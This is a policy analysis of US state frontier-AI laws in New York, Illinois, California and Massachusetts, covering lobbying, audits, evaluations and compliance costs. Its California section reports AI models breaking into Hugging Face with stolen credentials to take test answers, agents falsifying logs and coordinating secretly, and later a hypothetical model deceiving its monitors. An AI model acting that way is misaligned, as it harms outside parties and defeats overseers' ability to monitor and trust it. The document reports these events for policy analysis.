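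Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Registration doesn't show what a company wants, and Anthropic's public complaints at the time were about definitions, deadlines and fines.

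OpenAI's role is less clear. Lehane told Politico that New York was one of the successes of his "reverse federalism". Nathan Calvin of Encode agrees that the company was influential and says it watered down the act, largely by pressing Hochul to follow California. Although the two are opponents, both had a reason to make OpenAI look powerful, because Lehane was promoting a strategy and Calvin was warning people about it. Neither of them identifies a clause that OpenAI wrote or deleted.

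Lapowsky's sources, however, said that Tech:NYC had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had been asking for. Tech:NYC declined to comment, and Lapowsky does not specify which language it preferred. If the sources are right, the governor was not simply passing on the local industry's demands. In Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), its chief executive, Julie Samuels, nonetheless called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

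People on both sides of the bill raised money for Hochul's re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000 for her. San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reported that she also raised money in San Francisco with help from Samuels and Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions. The donations don't establish which side persuaded her. Public support for the bill evidently did not decide the matter either, although polls put it at 84% and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favour.

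### The governor's reasons

Hochul gave two reasons of her own. She wrote in her signing memo that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and said in her press release that building on California's law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

The complaint about specificity has some merit. The June text relied on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", so a developer could not have known in advance exactly how much risk was too much. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that plenty of laws work this way and leave the attorney general and the courts to settle what the words mean. If vagueness was the problem, Hochul could have asked legislators to define an unreasonable risk, but they deleted the rule instead. The amended law has more specific requirements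 for what a company must write down, but says less about how safe its models must be.

A unified benchmark explains more of the rewrite, including the revenue threshold and the borrowed definitions, but neither reason explains the fines. Berman and Oberfield say that Hochul pressed hard to reduce them, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions reports that she wanted a flat $1 million, the same as California's.

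Gounardes said that Hochul's office insisted on using the Californian text and that the sponsors could not persuade it otherwise. He told San Francisco Public Press that he had also felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks. The record shows only that the industry asked for a law like California's and that Hochul insisted on one. How much the industry's request influenced her can still only be inferred.

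### Did the floor become a ceiling?

Before the outcome was settled, one of Lapowsky's sources protested that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling". The sponsors thought the final deal had prevented this. Bores said it "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country.

Bores's claim was literally true. New York demands incident reports sooner than California and can fine repeat offenders three times as much. Large developers must also register, disclose their main owners and fund the new office. That office is part of a department with almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The office's power to add reporting duties could matter more than anything else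 the sponsors won.

The complaint is more accurate about the duties meant to prevent a disaster. New York had gone further than California on whether a company may release a dangerous model, how good its protections must be, and whether it must warn the state of a theft in time, but the rewrite brought it back to California's level. Supporters of a stricter law in a third state would then have had two examples against them instead of one.

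Gounardes tried to go further within two months. On 15 May 2026 he introduced Senate bill S. 10373, which would make every large developer hire an outside verifier each year. The verifier would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether its redactions were justified, then publish a summary. From 2029, developers could use only verifiers that the state had accredited. Unlike the release ban, this proposal was similar to one in another state, since Illinois was considering yearly audits that same month.

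## Which companies back duties beyond the common text

After New York cut its law back towards California's, other states faced pressure to add requirements. Illinois added a yearly audit. In California, OpenAI asked for rules on models still in training. The Massachusetts Senate voted to have outside evaluators examine the most capable models every four months. Anthropic and OpenAI each supported some of these additions, although the critics' account of entrenchment implies that companies would resist all of them. The two companies disagreed about the Massachusetts proposal.

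### Illinois: a yearly audit

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes SB 315 as sharing a core template with the California and New York laws and names the audit as the most notable addition.

Levi and colleagues describe how the audit works:

1. Each year, a large developer hires an independent third party with technical expertise in frontier AI safety.
2. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the act, which include following its own safety framework. The auditor also assesses the internal controls that the developer uses to comply.
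3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

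Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for help with biological weapons, to add filters to any model that scores above 60%, and to give no more than 50 employees access to the weights. An auditor who reads the test logs and access records could find that the company never tested one model, released another without filters after it scored 65%, or gave 200 people access to the weights. The auditor could also compare the company's internal records with the incident reports it sent to the state. That would help with a problem Bauer-Kahan raised in California, which is that outsiders cannot tell whether companies are reporting what they should.

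The audit would be much less useful for deciding whether 60% was a sensible cut-off. If the test was badly designed, a model could score 40% and still give real help with a pathogen, and the company would pass.

Vague promises limit an audit too. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and The Midas Project disagreed about when OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards. An auditor could have established which safeguards OpenAI had, but would have had to choose between two readings of the rule. A standard of substantial compliance allows the more lenient reading. Audits also give a company more reason to promise little in the framework that the law enforces. OpenAI published its "baseline" governance framework on 28 May, about two weeks after it told the Illinois Senate that it supported audits. The timing may be a coincidence, but if OpenAI uses that document in Illinois, the auditor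 will hold the company to it rather than to the more ambitious Preparedness Framework.

The findings may also come out late. If a company released a model in February 2028 without a promised test, the public might not read about it until 2029.

Even so, OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit is good evidence for the defenders of alignment. Neither California nor New York required an audit, and the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* noted that the audit remained contentious among some industry groups. OpenAI came to the idea late, less than a month before the legislature passed the bill. Anthropic had backed yearly audits since February, while OpenAI spent part of the spring supporting SB 3444, the Illinois bill with the liability shield. But OpenAI then asked Congress for the same duty and supported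 it in Massachusetts, neither of which it needed to do just to look cooperative in Illinois.

### California: rules for models still in training

SB 53's weak point became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test and the company had no duty to tell the state. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype it never meant to release. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's production database. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

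Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI noticed. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, though Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time the two teams spoke. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. Both could be true, since a security team can notice strange traffic without connecting it to a break-in elsewhere. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not applied its monitoring to all training and other runs in which models used tools.

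Three days after that post, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) later described a third element, a duty to notify organisations whose security a model had breached.

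Each request closely resembles something OpenAI had just said it was doing:

| What OpenAI asked California to require | What OpenAI had already announced for itself |
|---|---|
| Monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents | Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Strengthen security so that models cannot get around internal controls | Isolate model-written code more strictly, separate risky work from the internet and test the barriers continuously |
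| Give prompt written notice to an organisation whose systems or confidential data a model has compromised | Notify the owners of affected services directly |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success.)

The request still matters even though it matches OpenAI's own controls, because the company had adopted most of them only in the previous few weeks, and they took computing power and delayed training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI did not attribute all of this to the hack, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI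 training for two weeks* (2026). Another reason was Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

A company that pays for such monitoring has an interest in making its competitors pay too. But a legal duty would also stop competitors from gaining an advantage by monitoring less. Anthropic had defended SB 53 on the same grounds a year earlier. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" The rule would have addressed a real failure, so OpenAI's self-interest is a poor reason to reject it.

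A better reason to criticise the request is that it is narrow. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face hack, but not agents that falsified their own logs or secretly coordinated inside OpenAI without touching anyone else's systems. Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an internal message board since May. Officials would want to hear about that kind of behaviour before it led to an attack on another company.

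The notice Lehane described would also go to the victim. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own systems, so such a notice would mainly have told it who was responsible. For other serious incidents, Lehane supported federal reporting requirements, but none yet existed. California could instead have required developers to report these incidents to the office that already receives incident reports under SB 53.

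Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request, The Next Web reported. He wrote that policymakers still found it a new idea that a model could be dangerous before its release, and that it helped to have OpenAI say so. But he called the company's statement that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny" given how it had behaved at the time.

OpenAI published the request in the last days of the legislative session, leaving lawmakers little time to act on it. On 9 September, Lehane endorsed four California bills that lawmakers had already passed, none of which amended SB 53.

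### Two laws for auditors

Two of those four bills provide for outside scrutiny of AI. SB 813 requires a state agency to approve "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed both on 9 September, the same day OpenAI announced its support.

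A company risks very little by endorsing a bill on the day it is signed. The state senate gave SB 813 its final approval on 30 August by 37 votes to none, and the bill reached the governor on 8 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the four bills in the past, and said that it had changed its mind because of recent jumps in capability.

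SB 813 also places no duty on OpenAI, because it expressly does not require any developer to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. An approved organisation must send the state a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require it to disclose its findings on particular models. If a model harms someone and the case goes to court, the developer can cite an audit carried out under a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case.

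The two laws could matter more once another state makes outside checks compulsory. A poorly qualified auditor might approve a careless company, and one with a conflict of interest could be worse. Under SB 813, California must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins. California must also try to let one assessment serve several similar requirements, which would give companies the kind of alignment they say they want without removing any duties.

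### Massachusetts: outside evaluation every four months

The Massachusetts Senate's economic development bill, *Senate No. 3178*, contained a chapter on frontier AI, but on audits it would only have set up a commission to study them and report by March 2027. On 23 July, Senator Rush offered Amendment 471, which deleted the commission and made outside audits compulsory. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported that senators approved the whole package just after midnight the next day. The AI rules are now Section 164 of the Senate's version.

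The amendment, which the Senate printed as Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would give large frontier developers three connected duties:

- **Risk reports.** At least every 180 days, the developer publishes an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its released models, and from any internal models that are materially more capable. The report must contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.
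- **A yearly audit.** An outsider checks whether the developer has complied with the chapter's main requirements, much as in Illinois.
- **Independent evaluation.** At least every 120 days, outside evaluators assess each type of catastrophic risk, the developer's safeguards and the models' ability to automate AI research. They also review the latest risk report and state whether they disagree with any of its claims.

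The evaluators would get the developer's most capable models and the unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, such as a ban on copying or a requirement to work on its premises. It could pay the evaluators at market rates, but payment could not depend on their findings. The evaluators would publish their report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer.

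These powers would have mattered after the Hugging Face hack, when METR and Redwood Research had to leave OpenAI's safeguards out of their investigation. The amendment requires evaluations to cover safeguards and lets evaluators request whatever they reasonably need to assess them.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). Brian Peters, the company's head of North American government affairs, said at an event Anthropic sponsored that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework" (Moberg, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, 2026). He added that the government needed the power to step in if a company's claims turned out to be wrong. The Massachusetts rules would not grant that power, because the state could not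 use the findings to halt AI development.

OpenAI opposes the evaluations. Google does too, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. But Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI supported the proposal's independent audits.

### OpenAI's argument about confusion

OpenAI wants other states to adopt a uniform standard in line with Illinois's law. Donnie Fowler, the company's head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, which checks that the brake lights and windscreen wipers work. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and reassembling it several times a year. OpenAI also warned that these evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the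 risks lawmakers fear.

Lehane later added that OpenAI prefers the federal government to require technical assessments because the government can set consistent standards for security, access to highly sensitive information and assessors' qualifications.

The company has a reasonable worry about repeated evaluations. If five states each required them on their own schedule, it might have to give five outside groups access to its most dangerous models. Its safety staff would spend weeks answering similar questions, and the evaluators might still disagree because they had used different methods.

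But the amendment mostly does not create the inconsistency Fowler describes. Its yearly audit is very close to Illinois's. Both require generally accepted auditing standards, demonstrated competence, an assessment of whether the developer has substantially complied, and publication within 30 days. One audit firm could probably do most of the work for both states. The evaluation is an extra duty, but the laws in Illinois, New York and California don't forbid a company to undergo one. A developer would have more to do in Massachusetts, but it would know exactly what each state required.

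The car comparison also makes the Illinois audit sound more rigorous than it is. A car inspector tests the car against standards set by the state. The Illinois auditor is closer to someone who checks whether the owner followed a maintenance schedule that the owner wrote. The Massachusetts evaluators would examine the car itself, and Fowler is right that their work would be more intrusive and much more frequent.

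It is slightly unclear how often a developer would need an evaluation. It would need one at least every 120 days, or three a year. It would also have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report, and those reports are due every 180 days. If the evaluation must also take place within those 30 days, the two schedules don't match and the developer would need about four evaluations a year. Lawmakers could fix this by giving both duties the same interval.

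Yearly evaluations would be cheaper, but they could miss developments like those of summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into another company, and by 7 August it had decided that a different model might have critical hacking abilities. The public would have learned little about either from an evaluation done the previous autumn.

The amendment gives little support to the claim that it would slow releases, because it doesn't make any release wait for an evaluation. A developer could launch a defensive cybersecurity model and let the evaluators examine it in their next round. It might choose to wait for fear that a critical report would appear a month after the launch. That would be a real delay, but it would also mean that the prospect of outside scrutiny had made the company more careful. Evaluations would also take up staff time. But OpenAI had just shown that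 it was willing to stop training for two weeks when it judged the risk high enough, so delay alone can't be its objection.

OpenAI's arguments about standards and security are stronger. The amendment gives the Massachusetts attorney general a year after the act takes effect to develop a plan for the evaluation system, including qualification standards, but evaluations could start on 1 January 2027, well before those standards exist. The amendment also moves the start of the whole AI chapter to 1 July 2027, six months after the start date for the audits meant to check compliance with it. Private evaluators lack the classified knowledge that some nuclear and biological tests require. Giving more people access to a dangerous model also increases the risk of a leak, which on-site review reduces but does not eliminate.

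Massachusetts could address these problems with better drafting. It could start the evaluations after the attorney general publishes the standards. For the risks CAISI covers, it could also accept a CAISI test in place of a private evaluation if the test is at least as thorough and the findings are public. OpenAI already works with CAISI, so this change would spare it duplicate testing and keep classified work within the government. It would also be a much more careful approach than the exemption Lehane asked California for in 2025, because the company would have to undergo a test to benefit.

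Lehane's September post also weakens Fowler's position. He wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and that until Congress acts, states should "raise the bar". Massachusetts is trying to do that. OpenAI accepted that the common standard had grown when Illinois added audits, but it has not explained why an evaluation requirement in a fourth state is confusing if Illinois's audit requirement was not.

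### Where the Massachusetts bill stands

The evaluation requirement may never become law. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the House passed its own economic development bill on 8 July by 148 votes to 2, with no frontier AI rules in it. On 30 July the two chambers appointed six negotiators to settle the differences between the bills. One is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. He can argue for keeping them, but the House negotiators can insist on dropping them without giving up anything their own chamber voted for.

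The negotiators had not finished by 3 December. Neither chamber had held a recorded vote the week before, Katzen (2026) noted in *Beacon Hill Roll Call*. In mid-November, House majority leader Michael Moran said he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 of its outstanding bills, Lisinski reported in *Lower your expectations* (2026). By early December the House's chief budget negotiator was also warning that some might fail, while his Senate counterpart said he was optimistic.

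The bill expires if it has not reached Governor Maura Healey by the end of the session on 5 January 2027. Healey would also have to accept the AI rules, which she left out of her own economic development proposal while she was trying to attract AI companies to the state. The housing, tax and borrowing provisions in the same package could also cause the bill to fail, so its failure would be weak evidence that OpenAI and Google had defeated the evaluations.

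### Which additions each company accepts

OpenAI's record does not fit the simple charge that it supports only what it already does:

| Added duty | OpenAI's position | What OpenAI already did |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of compliance, in Illinois and Massachusetts | Supports it | No US law had required one |
| Monitoring and security during training, in California | Asked for it | It had adopted similar controls in the preceding weeks |
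| State-approved verification organisations, in California | Supports them | The law gives developers no new duty |
| Private evaluation every 120 days, in Massachusetts | Opposes it | CAISI tests its models under a voluntary agreement, and the EU Code expects outside evaluators |
| CAISI evaluation before release, in a federal law | Supports it | The same voluntary agreement |

OpenAI's positions depend more on who sets the standard and who controls the result than on whether a duty is new to it. The company supported the Illinois audit, which was new to it, but opposed outside evaluation in Massachusetts, which was partly familiar, while asking Congress for a version of it. The Illinois auditor measures the company mainly against promises the company wrote. Under the California request, OpenAI would monitor its own models. In Massachusetts, private evaluators would apply their own judgement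 and publish it, including any disagreement with the company's account. OpenAI accepts CAISI's judgement of its models, but its federal plan would let a release go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, and would stop states from adding their own requirements.

A more generous explanation for the timing of the California request is that a company that has tried a safeguard can tell lawmakers whether it works and what resources it takes. OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring is more useful to a legislator than a general promise to be careful. The critics' case would be stronger if OpenAI had asked for a rule it had followed comfortably for years.

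Anthropic has accepted more of these duties than OpenAI. It backed audits first, under its ratchet approach of adding duties state by state, and it supports the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts. It is hard to judge how much of a burden those would be. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has an agreement with CAISI and has signed the EU Code, so it already undergoes some outside testing. But neither commitment requires it to let private evaluators publish their disagreements three times a year, as the Massachusetts proposal would. Anthropic would run a real risk of embarrassment from this, and it has publicly supported the proposal while the outcome is still open.

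Anthropic's position on federal law is less clear. If Congress passed a bill like the draft Anthropic circulated in the autumn, Massachusetts might lose the power to require more frequent or more transparent evaluations than the federal law does.

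## What differing laws cost and who pays

OpenAI's complaint about Massachusetts was that inconsistent laws cause confusion without making anyone safer. If so, each additional law should require noticeable staff time and legal fees from developers. Critics claim that these laws burden the largest developers less than their smaller rivals.

### The differences that remain

The California, New York and Illinois laws share a template and differ mostly in administrative details. The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

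| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Fee for large developers | None | A share of the state's costs | A share of the state's costs |
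| Yearly audit | None | None | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Format of risk summaries for new models | No rule | No rule | Machine-readable |

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 and in Illinois both require an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly reports to directors. Davis Wright Tremaine overstates the difference between the states when it describes Illinois's channel as going beyond California's approach. California's rules are stronger in court, because if an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the company.

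### One developer's year of filings

This example uses a hypothetical large, privately owned developer in 2028, the first year in which all the duties in the three state laws apply. The developer has signed the EU Code, releases two frontier models and has one incident that all three states require it to report.

The company reviews its safety framework and publishes one version for all three states. New York requires the document to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, so a version written for New York should satisfy the other two. The company sends the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, which must also cover risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

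All three states accept a system card as the report on a new model. For Illinois, the company also provides the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The EU requires a separate Model Report with a fuller justification for the release.

Every three months, the company summarises the risks from models it uses internally. It can send the same summary to all three states.

In June, a model deceives the company's monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company writes one short statement with the date, what happened and why the incident qualifies, and sends it to four state offices within 72 hours, well before California's deadline. It also has to check whether the incident meets the EU's different definition of a serious incident, and may have to send the AI Office a separate report.

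Illinois requires the company to file a yearly statement listing its addresses, contacts and every owner with at least 5%. New York requires a similar statement, but if the company filed it at the start of 2027, the next one is due in 2029. If a new investor took a 6% stake, the company would probably have to update both statements. In the autumn, the Illinois auditor finishes its report, and the company publishes it with redactions and sends it to two state offices.

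That makes 19 submissions to state offices, but only seven different documents. Under California's law alone, the company would have made five submissions, each a different document. New York and Illinois add 14 submissions but two new documents, the Illinois registration statement and the audit report.

Of the two, only the audit takes much work, and it doesn't duplicate anything California or New York requires. If all three states required the same audit, harmonisation could save a company from repeating it for each state, but the company would still have to pay for it once.

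Law firms that advise developers also expect the extra work to be manageable. Crowell & Moring recommends a single compliance programme for all three states. Latham & Watkins says that programmes built for California and New York will need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois until the audits begin. These firms earn money from compliance work, so they have little reason to understate the burden.

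Most of the remaining duplication is between state and EU law, and aligning American laws with each other does not reduce it. The EU's computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure, so a developer can be required to give the EU a full report on a model that no state frontier law covers.

### Estimates of what compliance costs

There are few published estimates of what these laws cost a developer. California's official figures cover only the state's own spending. The California Senate's floor analysis of SB 53 reports that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, including eight staff positions. That estimate is only a rough guide because it included reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

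California pays for oversight from its general budget, while New York and Illinois charge the developers. If New York and Illinois each also spent $2 million a year and seven companies split each state's bill equally, each company would pay about $290,000 a year per state. Those fees would not pay for duplicate paperwork.

The only published estimate of a developer's own costs under a state frontier law appears to be in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart asked several AI chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how long a developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The version of the bill he described was stricter than the final law and included third-party audits.

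The 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage used in an official California study of privacy rules, and $1.1 million at $395 an hour, the highest market rate Rinehart cites in his related work. Even the higher figure is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

The method is weak, however. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and compared their answers with official estimates for other rules. One of these was a federal proposal to make developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Claude's estimate was 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280.

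Rinehart concluded that the chatbots' cost estimates were consistently much higher than the officials'. His numbers for the federal rule don't support that, since one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another's was only slightly above it. A gap between a chatbot's estimate and an official one also doesn't show which is wrong. Rinehart acknowledges that the estimates are "heroic" and cannot be considered definitive.

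Three trade groups, including TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. They may have been right, since Rinehart also cites a federal review that found serious errors in such estimates. But none of the numbers came from a developer's accounts. Developers have been complying with SB 53 since January 2026, so they could settle much of the dispute by publishing what they spend.

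Larger figures in the debate usually don't measure what AI laws cost frontier developers. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce warns that new rules will cost each small business in California nearly $16,000 a year, but those rules cover privacy and cybersecurity. A coffee shop that uses a chatbot has no obligations under SB 53. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. That estimate dates from 2021, before the EU adapted the act to cover models like those behind ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of a frontier developer's costs.

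### What a real patchwork might cost

The companies' best argument is about the cost of laws that other states might pass. Suppose all 50 states passed frontier laws with so little in common that a developer could reuse none of its compliance work. If complying with each law took 2,810 hours, the first year would cost about $14 million at the lawyers' wage and $55 million at the higher rate. That would be about 0.1% of revenue or less for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but between 3% and 11% for one that had just passed $500 million.

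This is an extreme case, but it shows that inconsistent laws would hurt the smallest covered companies most. Matching laws would therefore help newcomers more than OpenAI or Google, which weakens the simplest version of the critics' charge. The savings come from common definitions and forms, so states could achieve them without removing any of the duties they impose on companies.

The estimates also leave out the cost of delay. If conflicting rules held up a major model for a week, a large developer could lose more than it would spend on compliance in a year. But none of the three laws requires state approval before release, and the differences in the table give developers little reason to postpone one.

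### Does compliance create a moat?

A regulatory moat is a cost that established companies can afford but newcomers cannot. The $500 million threshold weakens the claim that state frontier laws create such a moat, because companies below it have only light duties. For example, the basic report on each new model lists items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so an employee could probably write it in a day.

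The Chamber of Progress argued that SB 53 would burden start-ups with heavy administrative work, but the letter quoted in the Senate's analysis was about an earlier version of the bill, with a threshold based on computing costs. The bill's sponsors, who like the Chamber gave no figure, replied that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily.

The threshold creates a jump in duties for a company that outgrows it. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer in January 2029 and comes under the Illinois audit rule 90 days later. Paperwork costing $283,000 would take about 0.06% of its revenue, a hundred times the share for a company earning $50 billion. That is still unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

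The audit could be a bigger obstacle. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because ordinary auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may have no audit experience. The firm advises developers to start looking early. If the largest companies reserve the best auditors, a newcomer may have to pay more or settle for a worse one. No one has published a price for these audits, so it is too early to say how serious this problem will be.

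OpenAI's request that California require monitoring during training revived the moat argument in August 2026. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, who said the proposal "pushes more costs" onto independent developers and "smaller upstarts". Kimura's company specialises in AI control systems and might gain customers if the law required more monitoring. He therefore has a reason to emphasise how hard monitoring is to build, but not to oppose the requirement. He accepted that the protections might be needed.

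OpenAI had made a similar point in its 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This is a good reason to exempt small companies. It also weakens OpenAI's complaint about the cost of differing state laws, because the main duties in those laws apply only to large firms.

Whether monitoring would create a moat depends partly on which developers California required to do it. If the duty covered only large developers, the upstarts Kimura described would be exempt. Much of the cost would grow with the size of the training run. If OpenAI's 20% figure holds for other developers, a company that trained half as much would need roughly half as much computing for monitoring. The engineering cost is harder to scale down. OpenAI has already paid for its engineering, which gives it a head start over any large rival that has not.

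### Rich laboratories with little revenue

The revenue threshold may exempt too many companies. Money from investors does not count as revenue, so an independent laboratory with few customers could spend $1 billion on training a model and California would still not require it to have a safety framework. A laboratory owned by a large technology company cannot avoid the requirement by having no sales of its own, because a developer must include the revenue of any company that controls it.

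A threshold based on training cost, like the one New York gave up, would cover that laboratory. But the Chamber of Progress pointed out that computing prices keep changing and that an expensive model may be less dangerous than a cheaper one. A developer also knows its previous year's revenue before a training run starts, but may not know what the run will cost until it is well under way. States could set both a revenue and a training-cost threshold and apply the main duties to any frontier developer that exceeds either one.

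By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer so that it covers "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory that can spend $1 billion on one model is plainly well resourced. The department must also consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this.
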